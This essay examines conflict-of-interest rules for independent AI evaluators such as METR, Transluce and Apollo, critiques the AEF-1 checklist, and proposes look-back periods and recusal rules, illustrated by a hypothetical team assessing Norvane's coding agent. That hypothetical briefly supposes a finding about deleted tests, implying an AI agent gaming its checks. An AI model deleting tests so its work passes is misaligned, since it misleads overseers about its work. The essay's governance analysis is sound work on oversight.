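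The open letter that the AI Evaluator Forum published in September 2026 is stricter on some points. It rules out payment that depends on the findings, which is probably the most dangerous conflict. It also states that no frontier AI company, whether the one under assessment or a competitor, should own or govern embedded evaluators. But nobody has to fill in a form to show that they have followed the letter.

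### METR's test and Transluce's rules

METR promises to mitigate conflicts where possible and to disclose the rest in its reports. Under its policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, staff must write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the person concerned contributed. They must then imagine publishing all of it and consider whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have materially less trust in the assessment.

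This is a good test because it doesn't depend on a list. It covers a sister's shares, a job that ended last year, a close friendship with the head of the team under review, and ties that nobody has thought of yet. The weakness is that METR's own staff apply it. People in a small field may regard a friendship with a lab employee as normal when an outsider would be startled by it. Barrios and colleagues found that people trust research much less once they learn of a conflict, so real outsiders may be harsher than METR's staff expect. METR could check by showing a few anonymised cases to people who don't work in AI.

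Transluce requires anyone who carries out or oversees an evaluation to report potential conflicts of interest, and may then recuse that person or supervise the work more closely. It always recuses people who work for the developer or have a significant financial interest in it, whether directly or through a spouse, partner or dependant. Transluce itself holds no equity in AI developers.

The minimum is clearer than METR's test, but it leaves gaps. The policy doesn't define "significant", so readers can't tell whether $5,000 of shares would count. It doesn't mention past jobs or pending offers. Recusal is compulsory only when the conflict involves the developer being evaluated, so an employee with a large holding of Anthropic shares could still work on an evaluation of OpenAI unless Transluce decided otherwise.

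Apollo Research accepts payment for its evaluations and argues that evaluators should receive a fair market price. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out pay that depends on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from companies that Apollo evaluates or expects to evaluate. The limit on investments matters now that Apollo is a company that can take investors' money. Like Transluce, Apollo recuses people with a financial interest in the company being evaluated, but it publishes only some details of its policy.

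### Past jobs and job offers

Joe Bak-Coleman, who also studies hidden industry ties in social media research, argues in two blog posts that these rules create an appearance of independence. AEF-1's checklist includes a question about whether staff "simultaneously work" for the company or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that an evaluator could truthfully answer no even if they had just left the company, had just finished consulting for it, or were considering a job offer from it.

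Scientific journals handle this with a look-back period. *PNAS* counts competing interests from the 48 months before submission, and the standard disclosure form for medical journals covers 36 months. Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages without drawing on the research into conflicts of interest, while the medical editors' policy takes about one page. The length comparison is a little unfair, because AEF-1 also covers access and transparency. But the missing look-back period is a real omission that AEF-1 could fix with one sentence.

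Bak-Coleman gives three examples of the gap. One comes from METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. An evaluator on that project was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist answer for simultaneous employment was "No". Bak-Coleman cites the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR, to its credit, appears to have told readers about the talks even though no checklist question covered them.

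Disclosure was still a weak remedy in this case, because Anthropic's redactions left readers relying on the team's judgement. The stakes were also unusually high, since a job at Anthropic might have come with very valuable shares. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that the company was preparing for what could be the largest stock market debut ever. METR later published a finding that Anthropic can't have welcomed, so there is no sign that the job talks softened the report, but an outsider can't tell what one team member argued for in private.

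Under the professional code for American accountants, an auditor who discusses a job with a client must tell the firm and leave that client's audit, returning only if the talks end without a job. METR could adopt the same rule with little disruption, because job talks are usually short and involve only one or two people. METR says it pays base salaries competitive with those at the top AI labs, which should make the labs' offers less tempting, but as a charity it can't offer its staff shares.

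Another example is Tom Cunningham, a former OpenAI economist now listed among METR's technical staff. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, credits him for work on evaluations and infrastructure. He posted about the move in September 2025, about five months before the assessment began. According to Bak-Coleman, the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his job at OpenAI.

A past job can bias someone in either direction. Cunningham reportedly quit over OpenAI's reluctance to publish unwelcome findings, so a sceptic could as easily suspect him of being too hard on the company as too soft. There is no evidence for either suspicion, and he was one contributor to a large report on four companies. Still, readers of the checklist should have been able to judge for themselves.

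Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people, and OpenAI listed him as a contributor to its safety report on GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated how models, including GPT-4o, respond to people with mental health problems. Accountants worry about such overlap because people are reluctant to find faults in something they have already helped to check. That risk seems modest here, since persuasion and mental health are different subjects, but a past consulting job is easy to disclose.

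Questions about an evaluator's past employment should also cover agreements that still apply after the job ends. Until 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and told them they could lose their shares if they refused. An evaluator bound by such an agreement might be unable to write an honest report on the company even years after leaving.

### Competitors' stakes

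AEF-1 forbids the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't expressly forbid the company's competitors from doing so. Bak-Coleman notes that requirement 2.2 would not prevent OpenAI from controlling an evaluator that assesses Anthropic. The evaluator would only have to disclose any stake OpenAI held.

His real example is Goodfire. Anthropic invested in the company in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still has its shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would let it continue the assessment work. The announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Anthropic was one of several investors in a $50 million funding round, so its share is probably small.

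Even a 1 percent stake in Goodfire would be worth $50 million at the $5 billion that OpenAI reportedly considered paying for the company. It's hard to say how Anthropic's stake would influence Goodfire. Anthropic might welcome an unflattering report about OpenAI, but as a shareholder it would also profit if OpenAI remained a satisfied client. The more practical worry may be that an investor could learn a competitor's secrets, so the assessment agreement should forbid Goodfire to share what it learns with any investor.

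Medical guideline panels, which recommend treatments to doctors, are stricter about competitors. Bak-Coleman cites the rules of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which treat a tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a product that competes with one the guideline covers. A panel member with such a tie can join the discussion, so the panel still has their expertise, but can't vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

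### Family, friends and shared offices

AEF-1 covers direct equity held by an evaluator's spouse or dependants, but Bak-Coleman objects that it has no specific question about other relatives, friends or former colleagues. Bak-Coleman's post opens with a parable in which a founder gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and then sets up a group to evaluate the company. The checklist wouldn't catch this, although the general duty to disclose relevant conflicts arguably should.

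In a report quoted by Gyges (2026) in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees. METR also disclosed that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have dated or lived with, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic altogether.

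That seems too strong a judgement on all of METR, because a friendship between two people needn't disqualify their colleagues. The disclosure is also too vague to settle the matter, since "strong social ties" could describe people who meet at parties or people who share a house. METR could report, without names, how many members of an assessment team live with, are related to or are in a relationship with someone at the company, and recuse those people.

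Shared offices may weaken evaluators' independence gradually. People who eat lunch together learn useful things from each other, but they find it more awkward to write damning reports about each other's work. Embedding evaluators in a lab adds to this effect. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also given the team equipment and workspace in its offices. The evaluators need to be there to do the work, but METR doesn't have to share its home office with lab employees as well.

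Rotating evaluators is the usual remedy. Charnock and colleagues think it can reduce familiarity bias and the risk that a company captures its evaluators over repeated assessments. But METR's website lists only 25 technical staff. If METR sent six new people to Anthropic each year, it would run out of new people in a little over four years, and each team would have to spend weeks learning how the company works. Replacing two of the six each year would make the same staff last much longer and keep people on the team who remember what Anthropic said in the previous assessment.

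### Conflicts that belong to the whole organisation

Bak-Coleman's remaining criticisms concern future access and donors. Recusing one person wouldn't resolve these conflicts, because they affect the whole organization. For example, an evaluator that wants a company to grant it access again next year has a reason to please that company now, and so does everyone on the evaluator's staff.

METR has said that its reliance on strong working relationships with companies influenced the design of its *Frontier Risk Report* project and some smaller decisions. It had a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by the report's conclusions.

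Although leaving out a weak claim is normally good editing, METR gave the companies' feelings as one of its reasons for doing so. An editor who expects complaints about unflattering claims will probably demand more evidence for them than for flattering ones. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found a similar imbalance in the standards of proof in studies of Meta. Avoiding comparisons could matter more, because a customer choosing between two labs would particularly want to know which has the weaker safeguards.

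Disclosing this pressure on a conflict form doesn't remove it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats independence as a feature of both the evaluators and the arrangements for access and computing power. It recommends written, multi-year access terms, and suggests checking whether participants can publish, replicate and continue an evaluation. An evaluator with a three-year agreement would still care about renewal, but much less in the first year than one whose access could end next month.

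Donors create a similar problem if they have invested in the labs. AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, the situation Bak-Coleman's first post was about. An evaluator can't recuse itself from its main source of income, but it can ask large donors whether they have shares in any frontier lab and publish the answers next to the donors' names. If a donor refuses to answer, the evaluator could publish that too.

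Bak-Coleman mentions only one response from people involved in the Forum, who contacted him after his first post and pointed him to AEF-1. He replied on 3 December 2026 with a post about AEF-1's loopholes. As far as is known, neither the Forum nor its members have publicly responded to that post. They could fairly answer that AEF-1 sets minimum conditions, and that requirement 2.4 covers any relevant conflict, whether or not the checklist has a question about it. But people filling in a long checklist tend to answer the questions in front of them, and METR's report on OpenAI suggests that they can overlook a recent job this way.

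### Ana, Ben and Chloe

Suppose a team of three will assess Norvane's coding agent. Ana left Norvane eight months ago. Ben's wife works there and owns $400,000 of its shares. Chloe has a job offer from Norvane and must answer by the end of the month.

The last column of the table describes an invented rule that borrows from medicine. It combines the 48-month look-back from *PNAS* with the voting ban from the guideline panels, and counts a pending offer as a financial tie. Evaluators don't usually vote, so the ban instead stops a person with a tie from deciding how to score the tests or what the report concludes.

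| | AEF-1 | Transluce's policy | Medical-style rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who left eight months ago | No specific question, but the general duty may require disclosure | Reports the tie, and Transluce decides what to do | Discloses the tie and can only advise |
| Ben, whose wife owns shares | Discloses the shares | Withdraws if the interest is significant | Discloses the shares and can only advise |
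| Chloe, who has an offer | No specific question, but the general duty may require disclosure | Reports the offer, and Transluce decides what to do | Discloses the offer and can only advise until she has declined it |

Under AEF-1, all three could stay, and the team could truthfully state that none of them was working for Norvane. Only Ben would have to answer yes to a specific question on the checklist. His household would lose $40,000 if the finding about deleted tests reduced the share price by 10 percent. Chloe could lose more than that if Norvane withdrew an offer worth several times her salary, but the checklist has no question about such offers.

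Under the medical-style rule, all three would have to disclose their ties, and none of them could write the conclusions. The team would need at least one new person to make the decisions, and preferably two so that they could check each other. Ana could show them where Norvane keeps its test records and tell them which explanations to distrust. Ben would be better suited to an assessment of another company, though his shares would count there as a tie to a competitor. Chloe could resolve her conflict by turning down the job.

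### The small pool of experts

Strict rules would exclude some of the people who know most about how labs work. Charnock and colleagues argue that barring everyone with earlier ties to a lab would be impractical and undesirable. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies developing it. Without such people, an independent team might not notice that a lab had given it the wrong logs.

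Medicine has also had trouble finding experts without conflicts of interest. In 1990 the *New England Journal of Medicine* stopped accepting editorials and review articles from anyone with a financial interest in a company whose product they discussed, or in its competitors. In 2002 the editors relaxed the rule to cover only significant interests, such as more than $10,000 a year from one company. They explained that in the previous two years they had been able to publish only one review of a new kind of drug treatment in one of their regular series. Critics thought the journal had given up too easily, but AI evaluation has far fewer experts than medicine, so a strict rule would probably be harder to keep there.

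The number of evaluators the rule excludes depends heavily on whether it covers competitors of their former employers. Suppose 60 people in the world can assess a frontier lab from inside, and each of five labs employed a different six of them in the past four years. If the rule bars people only from assessing their own former employer, 54 are available for each lab. If it also bars them from assessing competitors, only the 30 who worked at none of the labs in that period are available. Assessing all five labs at the same time with teams of six would require all 30.

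A sensible rule would therefore be strict about evaluators' ties to the company they evaluate and more relaxed about ties to its competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar rule for equity, which would forbid lead auditors to hold direct equity in the company they audit and require everyone else involved to disclose theirs. They also recommend public registers of conflicts, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit.

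A cooling-off period can also apply to the company. American law bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company for a year if the company hires a member of the audit team as, for example, its chief financial officer. Norvane could similarly promise not to recruit anyone from the team for twelve months after the report. This would have spared Chloe the choice without shrinking the pool of experts. Some evaluators would dislike losing a possible employer for a year, so they should hear about the promise before they join.
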